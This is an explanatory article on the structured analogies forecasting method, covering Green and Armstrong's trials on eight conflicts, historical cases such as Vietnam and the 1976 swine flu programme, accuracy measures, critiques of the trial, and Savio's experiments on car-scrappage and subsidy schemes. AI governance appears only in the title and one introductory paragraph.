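# Structured historical analogies as a way to forecast AI governance and deployment crises

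## How forecasting with structured analogies works

Structured analogies is a method of forecasting from past cases. Experts list events that resemble the situation in question, rate how closely each one resembles it and record how each one ended. A rule fixed beforehand then turns those records into a forecast. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposed the method for conflicts such as strikes, hostile takeovers and border disputes. In Green and Armstrong's trials on eight conflicts, reported in the journal version (2007), structured forecasts were right 46% of the time, against 32% for unaided judgment, in which experts had a description of the situation but no method.

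Governing artificial intelligence (AI) raises similar questions, such as how a government would respond to a disaster that an AI system caused, or whether rival laboratories would hold back a dangerous model. AI's own history is short, so people look to nuclear accidents, air crashes, financial panics and arms races. Structured analogies is a method of making these comparisons so that other people can check them. The situation to forecast is called the target, and each past case is an analogue.

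### Analogies without structure

Most people who forecast from history do it casually. Green and Armstrong cite a study of the Senate hearing on the first American programme of development aid, in which a third of the testimony rested on analogies. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) finds the same habit in the Johnson administration's 1965 decision to fight in Vietnam. Khong argues that officials used analogies to reason and forecast, not only to sell a policy they wanted for other reasons.

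Three analogues run through his book. Each implied a different prediction, so an official's choice of analogue largely determined the forecast. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, implied that a concession would lead to a larger war later. Korea implied that American troops could hold a line in Asia, at the risk of bringing China into the war. Dien Bien Phu, where the Viet Minh defeated the French in 1954, implied that a Western army with better weapons could still lose and withdraw.

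On 30 June 1965, during the troop build-up, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared the American and French wars in a memo titled *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*. France had fielded 470,000 men, including local forces, against about 350,000 Viet Minh, while the Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against as many as 194,000 Viet Cong. France had been a colonial power fighting a war that its public disliked, whereas 62% of Americans in a Harris poll that week approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. Bundy concluded that the similarities were superficial. The United States withdrew its last combat troops in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later.

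Several of the differences in Bundy's memo were real, but the memo looks poor in hindsight. Bundy examined only one analogue and had no scale for rating how much each difference mattered. His troop comparison looks much less reassuring once it includes the North Vietnamese army, a force of more than 300,000 that he mentioned but did not emphasize. His comparison of public opinion was worse, because it set American opinion in the first months of a large ground war against French opinion after seven years of one.

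Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, used the swine flu programme of 1976 as a case in *Thinking in Time* (1986), their book on how officials reason from history. In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread among more than 200 recruits, though health workers found no cases in the surrounding towns. On 10 March an advisory committee recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford agreed. More than 40 million people were vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among the recipients. The pandemic never came, and *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, reports that the credibility of public health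 suffered.

Accounts differ on how much the 1918 pandemic influenced the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. It "loomed large", according to Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. But Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, write that their own agency, the Center for Disease Control, deliberately played 1918 down and compared the threat with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 instead. They write that a memo from the health secretary's staff to the White House brought 1918 in. David Sencer, who directed the agency at the time, is hardly a neutral witness, since the next health secretary dismissed him. Even if he is right, the change of analogue would not have helped the forecast much, because 1957 and 1968 were pandemics too. Doctors had also documented two people with swine influenza viruses in 1974 and 1975, and neither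 infection had spread beyond the family. These cases were weaker matches for Fort Dix, because both patients had been in close contact with pigs and the recruits had not. However, neither case led to a pandemic, so a list made up only of pandemic years would omit them.

Nobody put a number on the danger either. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of a study of the programme, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) write that almost every expert Sencer heard from thought a pandemic less likely than not. Ford was told that the probability was "unknown". The senior doctors thought giving odds was unscientific and were proud of refusing to do it. In their later book, Neustadt and May drew two recommendations from the affair. The first was to make experts state odds, because as soon as two people give different numbers, somebody will ask why. The second was to ask "Alexander's question", named after Russell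 Alexander, a professor of public health who asked the committee on 10 March what evidence would change its mind and never got an answer.

Sencer and Millar still defend the decision, arguing that an unnecessary vaccination campaign is far better than a pandemic without one. They may be right, since even a small chance of another pandemic like the one in 1918 could justify vaccinating many people. But their argument depends on how small that chance is, which no one can learn by remembering 1918.

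Green and Armstrong argue that people who reason from analogies find one that supports the forecast they already favour and then stop looking. Their example is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency approved it by comparison with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar site, and did not look for others. Stewart and Leschine objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show whether it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

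### Comparison classes and base rates

One remedy is to look at many past cases and count how they ended. The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in the 1970s led a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that about a year into the work, he asked everyone to write down how long they would need to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development, to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and to think of them at the same stage.

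Fox could recall quite a few teams. About 40% of them had never finished, and the rest had all taken between seven and ten years, as far as he could recall. Kahneman then asked how their own team compared with the others, and Fox said it was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the textbook.

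Fox had placed the team in a comparison class, often called a reference class, which is a group of past cases that a forecaster treats as alike in order to count their outcomes. The base rate is the share of the class that ended in a given way, here 40% for giving up. Kahneman starts with the base rate, which is the prediction to make about a case when its category is all one knows, and then moves the forecast up or down based on facts particular to the case. Fox's last answer was such an adjustment, and it made an already grim forecast slightly worse.

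Minutes earlier, Fox's own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He remembered the other teams but had not used them in his estimate. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) see this as a general tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. According to a passage from their article reprinted in *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nobody at the meeting disputed Fox's figures, but they dropped the subject.

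The anecdote is weak evidence, as Kahneman admits. He calls the close match between forecast and result a fluke, and the base rate came from Fox's memory rather than a written list. Fox would also have reported a different rate if he had defined the class differently, say by counting textbooks of every kind. This problem is worse when there are few comparable cases. A 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, which Green and Armstrong describe, provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked 123 people to estimate when they would finish a computer assignment. Unaided estimates were too optimistic. People who first recalled similar situations were less biased, especially if they also described how those situations related to the assignment, and the proportion who finished ahead of their own estimate was twice as high.

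The structured analogies method weights each analogue by a score for how closely it resembles the target, whereas a base rate gives every case in the comparison class the same weight. One close analogue can therefore outweigh several distant ones, and a forecaster can work with three or four cases, too few for a base rate to mean much. The drawback is that someone has to supply the scores.

### The five steps

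Green and Armstrong divide the work between an administrator, who runs the exercise, and the experts. The administrator first describes the target. The description should be accurate, complete and short, and the administrator should take advice on it from either unbiased people or people with opposing biases. In the trials, no description was longer than two pages, and each came with a list of three to six possible outcomes. The list is important because every analogue must later fit one of these outcomes.

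Next, the administrator selects experts who are likely to know of similar situations. A specialist in the target situation may not know of any. Green and Armstrong suggest using at least five experts and adjusting the number according to how much they know about analogous cases, how widely their answers vary and how much an accurate forecast is worth.

In the third step, each expert describes as many analogues as possible, without yet considering how similar they are. This is meant to keep the experts from stopping at the first convenient case, as the officials did with Milford Haven. The experts also state how they know about each analogue, since negotiating a strike provides a different sort of evidence from reading about one. The forecast's case pool consists of all the analogues that the administrator admits under a stated rule.

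In the fourth step, the experts list the similarities and differences between each analogue and the target, then rate the analogue's similarity on a scale where 0 means no similarity, 5 means similar and 10 means high similarity. They then match outcomes by choosing, for each analogue, the outcome on the administrator's list that is closest to what happened in that case. Bundy's memo contained a fair amount of comparison but no similarity ratings or outcome matching.

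Last, the administrator uses a rule to derive a forecast from each expert's analogues. Green and Armstrong adopted the outcome of the highest-rated analogue. If two analogues tied for the highest rating, they chose the outcome with the most support across all of that expert's analogues. An administrator could instead choose the most common outcome, or the one with the highest total rating. Green and Armstrong care more that the rule is chosen in advance, for consistency and so that others can repeat the exercise. An administrator who picks the rule after seeing the answers can usually find one that gives the forecast they want.

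The method does not ask experts for their forecast because, although they hold useful information, they do not process complex information reliably. Fox, for example, did not do so until Kahneman questioned him. In 22 cases in the trials, experts made a forecast that contradicted the analogues they had listed and rated. However, an expert may understand something about an old case that no rating captures, and Green and Armstrong tested this argument. In a version of the method called semi-structured analogies, the experts make the final forecast themselves after listing and rating their analogues.

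### A completed questionnaire

Green and Armstrong print one expert's answers for a conflict they called Telco Takeover. A telecommunications company, disguised as Expander, had turned down an offer to buy the mobile business of another, Localville, and had made a hostile bid for the entire corporation. The experts had four outcomes to choose from:

- A: the bid fails completely.
- B: Expander buys only the mobile operation.
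- C: the takeover succeeds at or near the offer price of $43 a share.
- D: the takeover succeeds at a substantially higher price.

The expert had more than 20 years' experience in managing conflicts, spent an hour on the task and listed three analogues.

| Analogue | Source | Likenesses and differences | Similarity rating | Matched outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | Personal experience | Same issue, different industry | 8 | C |
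| Merger of government agencies | Personal experience | Also a takeover, but on government orders | 4 | D |
| Merger of facilities | Personal or family experience | Combined similar operations | 3 | B |

The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the rule gives C. Counting analogues would have given no answer, since each of the three points to a different outcome. Adding up the ratings also gives C, with 8 of the 15 points (53%), against 4 for D (27%) and 3 for B (20%). These shares measure similarity, and a higher similarity rating may not mean a higher probability, though some conversion is necessary when a question calls for a probability. Using the shares as probabilities here would give outcome A a probability of zero, only because this expert had not thought of a failed bid.

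The expert's own forecast was also C, so the structured and semi-structured versions agree in this case. With several experts, the administrator would apply the rule to each questionnaire and then need another rule to combine the results. The simplest is to choose the outcome that most of the questionnaires indicate.

The entries in the last column may not all be reliable. Outcome D describes a takeover at a substantial premium over the offer price. It is unclear what the premium was when a government ordered its own agencies to merge, but the expert had to choose an outcome from the list. The poor match did not affect the forecast because the agency merger had a rating of only 4, but a rating of 9 would have changed the forecast to D. Green and Armstrong suggest that administrators might check the facts of well-documented analogues and correct bad matches, and an exercise with real stakes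 should include this check. A carefully completed questionnaire can still produce a wrong forecast, and only 8% of the structured forecasts for this takeover were right.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers score forecasts from structured analogies and competing methods in three main ways, depending on whether the forecaster names an outcome, estimates a quantity or states a probability.

The usual measure for named outcomes is percent correct, which means little without a comparison to chance. If a target has four possible outcomes, someone picking at random will be right 25% of the time. If 8 of 20 experts forecast it correctly, they score 40%. The share of wrong forecasts falls from 75% under guessing to 60%, and that 15-point drop is a 20% reduction in error. Green and Armstrong report many of their results this way. Deciding which outcome happened also takes judgment, since real events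 seldom fit a list exactly. Green and Armstrong asked five people who knew the true endings to rate the options, and counted the one with the highest median rating as correct. Percent correct gives no credit for a near miss. In a takeover case, a forecast that picks the wrong option but is right about whether the takeover succeeds scores the same as one that is wrong about both.

Beating chance is also easy when one outcome is much more common than the others. If nine in ten bills die in committee, a forecaster who always predicts that outcome will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about any particular bill. In such cases, the base rate is a better benchmark than chance.

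For quantities such as costs and durations, the measure is percentage error, which is the gap between the forecast and the actual figure, divided by the actual figure. The most cautious member of Kahneman's team forecast 30 months for work that took 96, a gap of 66 months and an error of 69%. Percentage error cannot exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high. A guess of 24 years for the same project would have been wrong by 200%.

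The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the 53% for outcome C in the Telco example is treated as a probability, it scores (0.53 − 1)², or about 0.22, if C occurs and 0.53², or about 0.28, if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecast as close to 50% as this one scores about the same either way. A forecast of 90% would score 0.01 if the event occurred and 0.81 if it did not. Some forecasting tournaments add up the squared differences for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so readers need to know which version each tournament used before comparing scores.

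## Experiments on forecasting the outcome of conflicts

The main evidence for structured analogies comes from one trial, in which Green and Armstrong asked experts how eight real conflicts had ended. Experts who used structured analogies were more accurate than experts who relied on unaided judgment, but students who acted out the conflicts did better than both groups.

### The trial and its results

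The conflicts ranged from one employee's complaint about her pay grade to a stand-off between two armies. Armstrong had used three of them in earlier research, and Green wrote up the other five from press reports, a television documentary and interviews with people involved. Most descriptions used false names so that experts could not remember the outcome. Green and Armstrong also discarded eight responses from experts who recognised the dispute. Green described the real cases in two papers on other ways to forecast conflicts, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005).

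Green recruited the experts by e-mail, mostly through mailing lists likely to include specialists in conflict or forecasting. He sent people only the conflicts relevant to their field, so a specialist in employment disputes did not receive a problem about selling fridges in supermarkets. Experts in the structured group filled in the analogies questionnaire, while those in the unaided group picked an outcome from the list, with no instructions on how to forecast.

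The table gives the share of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. The averages give each conflict equal weight.

| Conflict | Real case | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | Alltel's hostile bid for CenturyTel, 2001 | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists Protest | Dutch artists' sit-in at a museum over state support, late 1960s | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
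| 55% Pay Plan | American football players' demand for 55% of revenue, 1982 | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Personal Grievance | Pay-grade dispute at a New Zealand students' association | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Zenith Investment | British Steel's decision on investing in new technology | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| Distribution Channel | Philco's plan to sell appliances through supermarkets, 1961 | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
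| Water Dispute | Stand-off between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses Dispute | New Zealand nurses' pay claim, 2000 | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average | | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Experts who used structured analogies forecast more accurately than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. Overall, 54% of their forecasts were wrong, compared with 68% for unaided experts, who did barely better than chance. On the telecommunications takeover, experts using structured analogies did worse than chance.

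Green and Armstrong checked the difference with a permutation test. If the method made no difference, the gap in each conflict would be as likely to favour unaided judgment as structured analogies. The eight gaps have 256 possible combinations of directions, and 11 of these give an average at least as favourable to structured analogies as the observed one. That is about 4%, the probability that Green and Armstrong report. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only results in favour of the method. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large results against it, gives about 9%, above the usual threshold of 5%. Green and Armstrong had predicted the direction beforehand, which is the normal justification for a one-tailed test, but the two-tailed figure is more suitable for readers who think structured analogies might make forecasts worse.

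### Which experts did better

Some experts in the structured group recalled several analogues and others recalled none. Green and Armstrong compared their accuracy and looked at whether the experts knew their analogues firsthand.

| Forecasts from experts who had | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No analogue (their own forecast) | 44 | 34% |
| One analogue | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more analogues | 44 | 56% |
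| An analogue from their own or a close contact's experience | 50 | 49% |
| An analogue from other sources | 45 | 37% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |
| All other cases with analogues | 72 | 39% |

Experts who recalled one analogue were only slightly more accurate than those who recalled none, and most of the method's advantage came from experts who recalled at least two. It is unclear why a second analogue should help, because the rule uses only the closest one. A longer list may give the expert a better case to choose from. Alternatively, experts who list more analogues may just know more or try harder, in which case asking other experts for longer lists would not make them more accurate. Separating these explanations would require a trial that randomly assigns some experts to stop after one analogue.

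The 60% figure is the most impressive in the study but also one of the least reliable. It comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict. Because the average weights each conflict equally, changing one forecast for a conflict that had three would move the result by about four percentage points. Green and Armstrong also defined this set of forecasts by combining two characteristics that were each associated with higher accuracy in the same data, and a combination chosen that way usually looks better than it will in a new trial.

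Years of experience did not help. Structured forecasts from experts with at least five years in conflict management reduced error by 21% compared with chance, while forecasts from those with less experience reduced it by 26%. Experts who rated their experience with similar conflicts highly reduced error by 16%, and those who rated it low reduced it by 31%. An administrator would therefore do better to select experts by the analogues they can supply than by their careers, though this is only possible after the experts have answered.

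Experts who worked with colleagues were no more accurate than those who worked alone. Collaborators were right 42% of the time and solo experts 44%, although the collaborators spent a median of 45 minutes on the task instead of 30 and had a median of 14 years' experience instead of five. Green and Armstrong therefore recommend that experts work alone. These results are weak support for a general rule, because only 22 forecasts came from collaborators and the experts chose how to collaborate. Collaboration did help in later experiments with interaction groups, which are moderated meetings where participants agree on one forecast.

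### Deriving the forecast

The experts' own forecasts (the semi-structured version of the method) were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the preset rule. In the 22 cases where experts contradicted their own analogues, the experts were right 25% of the time and the rule 45%, a difference of about four forecasts. This is some evidence that experts add little by overruling their analogues, but the difference is too small to show that overruling them always does harm.

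In the completed Telco questionnaire, the rule and the expert both wrongly forecast a takeover at the offer price. The expert rated the likelihood that more time would change the forecast at 0, meaning almost no chance. Alltel bought only CenturyTel's mobile business, for $1.65 billion. The expert had given the lowest rating to the merger of facilities, the analogue that matched this outcome.

Using only the closest analogue discards a lot of information, so Green and Armstrong tried four rules that used all 210 analogues with ratings and outcomes:

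- Taking the outcome with the most analogues was right 40% of the time.
- Taking the outcome with the highest total similarity rating was right 39% of the time.
- Dividing each expert's analogues among the outcomes in proportion to their total ratings gave 40%.
- Dividing them in proportion to the average rating for each outcome gave 39%.

The last two rules can give different results when several analogues support the same outcome. Suppose an expert lists two analogues for outcome A, rated 8 and 4, and one for outcome B, rated 6. Dividing the weight in proportion to total ratings gives A two thirds, because it has 12 of the 18 rating points. Dividing it in proportion to average ratings gives each outcome half, because both average 6.

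All four pooling rules did worse than the closest analogue alone, possibly because experts were instructed to list cases without considering how similar they were, so the lists would include some poor matches. Green and Armstrong chose their rule before testing its accuracy, so they did not simply report the best of five. But a lead of six or seven points in eight conflicts is weak evidence that the closest analogue will also be the best guide in other fields.

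### Weaknesses of the trial

The two groups of experts may have differed from the start. Green began by sending equal numbers of each version to a mailing list of conflict specialists. The structured version took more work, and few people returned it, so most of his later appeals asked for structured analogies with collaboration. He then asked for forecasts for whichever combinations of conflict and method still had too few. As a result, the groups came partly from different lists, and the structured group consisted of people willing to do the longer task.

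Green and Armstrong reply that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted expertise, not a representative sample. That is a reason not to select experts at random, but they could still have randomly assigned the experts they chose to use the method or not, which would have made the two groups comparable. A better defence is that more experienced experts were no more accurate in this trial, so a difference in expertise between the groups would probably not have produced the gap, though a difference in effort might have.

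Another problem is that Green and Armstrong counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgment although they came from experts who had been asked to use structured analogies and recalled none. They argue that this favoured unaided judgment, because these forecasts were slightly more accurate on average than the 62 from people who had received the unaided version. But all eight "unaided" forecasts for the Water Dispute and all eight for Telco Takeover came from experts who had looked for an analogue and found none, so the trial had no real unaided group for those two conflicts. The 42-point gap in the Water Dispute, the largest in the study, is therefore between experts who could think of a similar case and experts who could not.

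A fairer comparison keeps all experts in the group they started in, as medical researchers do when some patients fail to take a drug. The published tables allow this for the six conflicts that had a real unaided group. Experts who received the structured version, including those who found no analogue, were right about 43% of the time, compared with about 32% for experts who received the unaided version. The advantage falls to 11 points and appears in four of the six conflicts, and the one-tailed p-value rises to about 0.06.

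The result also depends heavily on two conflicts. The Water Dispute and the 55% Pay Plan, with gaps of 42 and 39 points, account for about three quarters of the total gain. Without them, the average advantage falls from about 14 points to under 5, and the one-tailed probability rises to 17%. This is a harsh test, since removing the two best results would make almost any method look weaker. If the best and worst results (the Water Dispute and the Nurses Dispute) are removed instead, the average advantage stays at about 14 points. The median gap is 10 points. Structured analogies probably helped, but eight conflicts are too few to show precisely how much.

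There are reasons to be careful with both of the large gaps. The 55% Pay Plan was barely disguised, since its description named the National Football League, the players' union leader and the year, 1982. Experts answered about twenty years later and could have used the 1994 baseball strike, which ended that season early, as an analogue. A forecaster in 1982 could not have. Memory of the football strike itself is a less likely explanation for the gap, because the unaided experts read the same description and scored below chance.

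It is hard to decide which answer was right for the Water Dispute. Green reports modest agreement among the five people who rated the options, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. No option received the top rating from a majority in the Water Dispute, the Nurses Dispute or the Personal Grievance, so a forecast marked right in these conflicts was only the closest available description of what happened. Green also wrote most of the lists of options after the conflicts were over, when it is easier to know which outcomes to include.

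Some of these objections came up earlier, over Green's first experiments with other methods. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) replied to reviewers who thought the samples too small, arguing that people forecasting the behaviour of others do not need to be representative and that between five and 20 experts are enough. This is a fair answer about the number of experts, but the test of structured analogies is limited by the number of conflicts.

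Another worry was that researchers choose conflicts that are interesting because they are hard to predict, which would put unaided judgment at a disadvantage. Armstrong checked whether role-playing had helped more on the hard conflicts than on the easy ones, and found no sign that it had. Structured analogies also helped about equally on both, reducing error by about 20% on the four conflicts that unaided experts found hardest and on the four they found easiest.

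Finally, the people who devised the method also ran the trial, chose the conflicts and wrote up the results. Armstrong had supported Green's work from the beginning. He writes that he expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper because it challenged existing beliefs, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. The results may still be right, and the researchers published their materials and reported unfavourable findings. Armstrong himself suggested that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the experiments that tested it, and structured analogies likewise need to be tested by a sceptic.

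### Novices, game theorists and role players

Green and Armstrong put the same conflicts to other groups, first to students who had no relevant expertise. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), the students were right 29% of the time and experts 32%. The expert figure comes from the same 106 forecasts as in the structured analogies trial, so it is not separate evidence that experts do badly. Among those forecasts, experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time and the other experts 29%.

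Unaided experts were less accurate than people expected. Before giving talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences how accurate they thought each group would be. The 77 people who gave usable answers expected experts to be right 45% of the time and students 30%. Green and Armstrong suggest that unaided experts struggle because the parties in a conflict react to each other too many times for anyone to work through in their head. Experts also rarely get quick, clear feedback that would help them learn from their mistakes.

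Kahneman advises thinking of a case as a member of a class, so Green and Armstrong asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way. Other students chose the most likely outcome. Both groups were right 33% of the time, so imagining a class of cases without recalling any real ones did not improve accuracy. If structured analogies do work, the benefit probably comes from facts about real cases, and rewording the question cannot provide that benefit to people who don't know any such facts.

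Green's 2002 study tested how well experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, could forecast the outcome of conflicts. He wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts. Of the 90 who gave a reason for refusing, 72 said they were too busy, while others thought that game theory or their own speciality did not suit the problems, or that they had too little information. The 21 who took part were right 37% of the time across six conflicts, against 28% for unaided judgment. But one of the six, about a drug company's board, did not involve two sides dealing with each other. Armstrong calculated that without it the game theorists scored 28%, about the same as chance.

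Commentators objected that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that their concerns did not threaten his conclusions. He then tested the objection by adding three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had written about. The game theorists were more accurate on these, at 39%, but their average across all eight conflicts was 31%, the same as for students using unaided judgment. Game theorists with more experience in the field were no more accurate. There is no sign that any of them built a formal model, so the experiments don't show how accurate forecasts from such models would be.

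The most accurate method was simulated interaction, in which people play the parties to a conflict and their decision becomes the forecast. For the Nurses Dispute, Green formed groups of five, nearly all of them students, with two people playing managers, two playing union negotiators and one playing a mediator. Each person read their own role and then the description of the conflict. The two sides then negotiated, and had to accept the mediator if they had not agreed after 30 minutes. Each group made one forecast by choosing the option on the list that best matched its decision, and 18 of the 22 forecasts matched the real outcome.

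The table compares the results for these groups with those for structured analogies. The students' average is slightly higher than in the 2004 paper on expertise because it includes more forecasts.

| Conflict | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | 29% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| Artists Protest | 5% | 6% | 27% | 29% |
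| 55% Pay Plan | 13% | 29% | 57% | 60% |
| Personal Grievance | 35% | 43% | 36% | 60% |
| Zenith Investment | 35% | 22% | 38% | 59% |
| Distribution Channel | 15% | 23% | 50% | 75% |
| Water Dispute | 51% | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses Dispute | 64% | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Average | 31% | 31% | 46% | 62% |

Simulated interaction was more accurate than structured analogies in every conflict except the Water Dispute, where they were almost equally accurate. It was also more accurate than game theorists and unaided students in all eight conflicts, so its advantage over them does not depend on one or two cases. Green got even more accurate forecasts by combining the simulation groups' decisions. The most common decision among the groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts, while the most common forecast among game theorists was right for three.

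The game theorists forecast the Water Dispute correctly 75% of the time without listing any analogues, and the students were right about half the time. This was a fairly easy conflict to forecast, so the 92% accuracy of structured analogies is less remarkable than it looks.

In 2002, before the structured analogies trial appeared, Armstrong had suggested that analogies might give forecasts as accurate as role-playing at a lower cost. Analogies were cheaper, since an expert working alone needed about half an hour, while Green used 170 students to produce 17 forecasts for Zenith Investment, but they were 16 points less accurate. A simulation is probably the better choice for forecasting a single important negotiation if the forecaster can describe the parties well enough for others to play them. Analogies require less knowledge of the participants, and they may be the only practical choice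 when a conflict involves too many parties to act out or would take years.

No independent team seems to have repeated the conflict trial. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports 45% accuracy for structured analogies, but it covers an earlier stage of the same eight-conflict project. The closest outside evidence Green and Armstrong found on analogies in business was a 1993 study by McIntyre, Achabal and Miller, which used a related procedure to forecast sales during promotions of two products. The forecasts were no more accurate than an expert buyer's.

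## Experiments on forecasting policies and large projects

In the conflict trial, experts chose one outcome from a short list. Governments often need a number instead, such as how many people will take up a subsidy. Three later studies used analogies to forecast the outcomes of public policies and a space mission, and the gains over unaided judgment were small and inconsistent. Groups that discussed their forecasts did much better, but the experiments were not designed to show why.

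The three studies are not independent, because Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, a forecasting researcher, supervised one and co-wrote the other two. All three tested semi-structured analogies, in which the experts make the final forecast themselves, so they provide little evidence about the preset rule that defines the full method.

### Savio's experiments on subsidy schemes

Before a government launches a scheme, it may commission an impact assessment or a cost-benefit analysis, but these are too slow and expensive to carry out for every option. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, Savio (2010) proposed using quick expert forecasts to draw up a shortlist first. He tested the idea by giving people disguised descriptions of real schemes. About half the participants listed and rated analogues before forecasting, and the others forecast without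 a method.

Savio ran five experiments, using one of them only to try out his materials. The table shows the average percentage error in the other four.

| Forecasters | Schemes | Unaided judgment | Semi-structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 undergraduates | Hybrid-car tax credit (US), carbon-based car tax (EU), laptop subsidy (Greece) | 54% | 50% |
| 8 European environment officials | The same three | 42% | 52% |
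| Postgraduate students | Car-scrappage schemes in Canada, France and the US | 3,028% | 3,300% |
| 10 policy experts | The same three scrappage schemes | 713% | 315% |

The officials did worse with analogies on all three schemes. Savio thinks most of them had the wrong expertise, since they specialised in subjects such as nature and biodiversity. They struggled to think of analogues and did not know how the ones they recalled had ended. He also stayed in the room while they answered, which may have put them under pressure.

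For the last experiment, he looked for people who worked on climate or transport policy at research centres, charities, consultancies and a government department. He contacted more than 90 people to get ten usable sets of answers. He also added five outcome bands to the form so that people could match each analogue to one.

Analogies cut the experts' errors by more than half, but this result depends entirely on the Canadian scheme. Canada offered rewards for scrapping old cars, and owners handed in only 0.375% of the eligible vehicles in seven months. A guess of 8% would therefore be less than eight percentage points out but have an error of about 2,000%. Without Canada, the average error was 26% for unaided experts and 29% for those using analogies.

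Errors in percentage points avoid this problem. The next table gives them for the ten experts, along with the governments' own forecasts.

| Scheme | Actual result | Government forecast | Government error | Unaided experts | Experts with analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: eligible cars scrapped in 7 months | 0.375% | 0.729% | 0.4 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| France: share of new cars registered through the scheme in 5 months | 19.5% | 11.6% | 7.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
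| US: share of budget spent in 4 months | 93% | 33% | 59.7 | 19.8 | 32.4 |
| Average | | | 22.6 | 11.2 | 14.0 |

On this measure the unaided experts had the lower average error, because the American scheme now dominates the average. Savio also calculated the ratio between the two methods' errors for each scheme and averaged the ratios, which gives every scheme equal weight. By that measure, errors were 7% lower with analogies. One of the Canadian errors seems to be a misprint, since Savio lists it as 12.33 points but gives a percentage error that implies 4.6. Correcting it would raise the 7% to about 18%, though unaided experts would still have the lower average in percentage points. With five experts per method and three schemes, which method appears more accurate depends on the measure used.

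The new form also let Savio apply Green and Armstrong's rule, which takes the outcome band of each person's closest analogue as the forecast. For the students, the rule was right in 3 of 13 forecasts, about what random guessing among five bands would achieve. For the experts, it was right in 8 of 15, while the bands they chose themselves were right in 9. These results gave no sign that the rule beats experts' own judgment, although it narrowly did in the conflict trial.

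Following the closest analogue gave the right answer in 8 of the 15 forecasts, whereas always choosing the lowest band, without any analogues, would have been right in 10. The closest analogue pointed to the lowest band in 11 forecasts. That band was correct for Canada and France but badly wrong for the United States, where the rule failed every time. Savio noticed that many of the experts had reused some of the same analogues for all three schemes, and he suspects that they never adjusted to the much larger American one.

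He nevertheless concludes that experts should follow their analogues more closely. Their forecasts were off by about 5 points on average when the closest analogue indicated the right band, and by 24 points when it indicated the wrong one. However, five of the seven cases with a wrong indication came from the American scheme, on which the unaided experts also made their largest errors. In the analogies group, the two most accurate forecasts for that scheme were off by 6 and 7 points, and both came from experts who chose the highest band although their closest analogue indicated the lowest.

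Recalling more analogues did not improve accuracy either, although in the conflict trial experts who recalled at least two had been more accurate. The expert who listed the most, three for each scheme, had the largest average error. This compares only five people, so it is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

Subject knowledge affected accuracy much more than the method did. On the same scrappage schemes, the postgraduates erred by an average of 33 points without a method and 37 with analogies, about three times the experts' errors. In the conflict trial, by contrast, unaided experts scored little better than students. People who work on transport policy may have a fair idea of how many drivers respond to such offers, and scrappage schemes were in the news at the time. Savio disguised the descriptions and asked people whether they recognised them, but experts could have drawn on general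 knowledge of recent schemes without identifying the one described.

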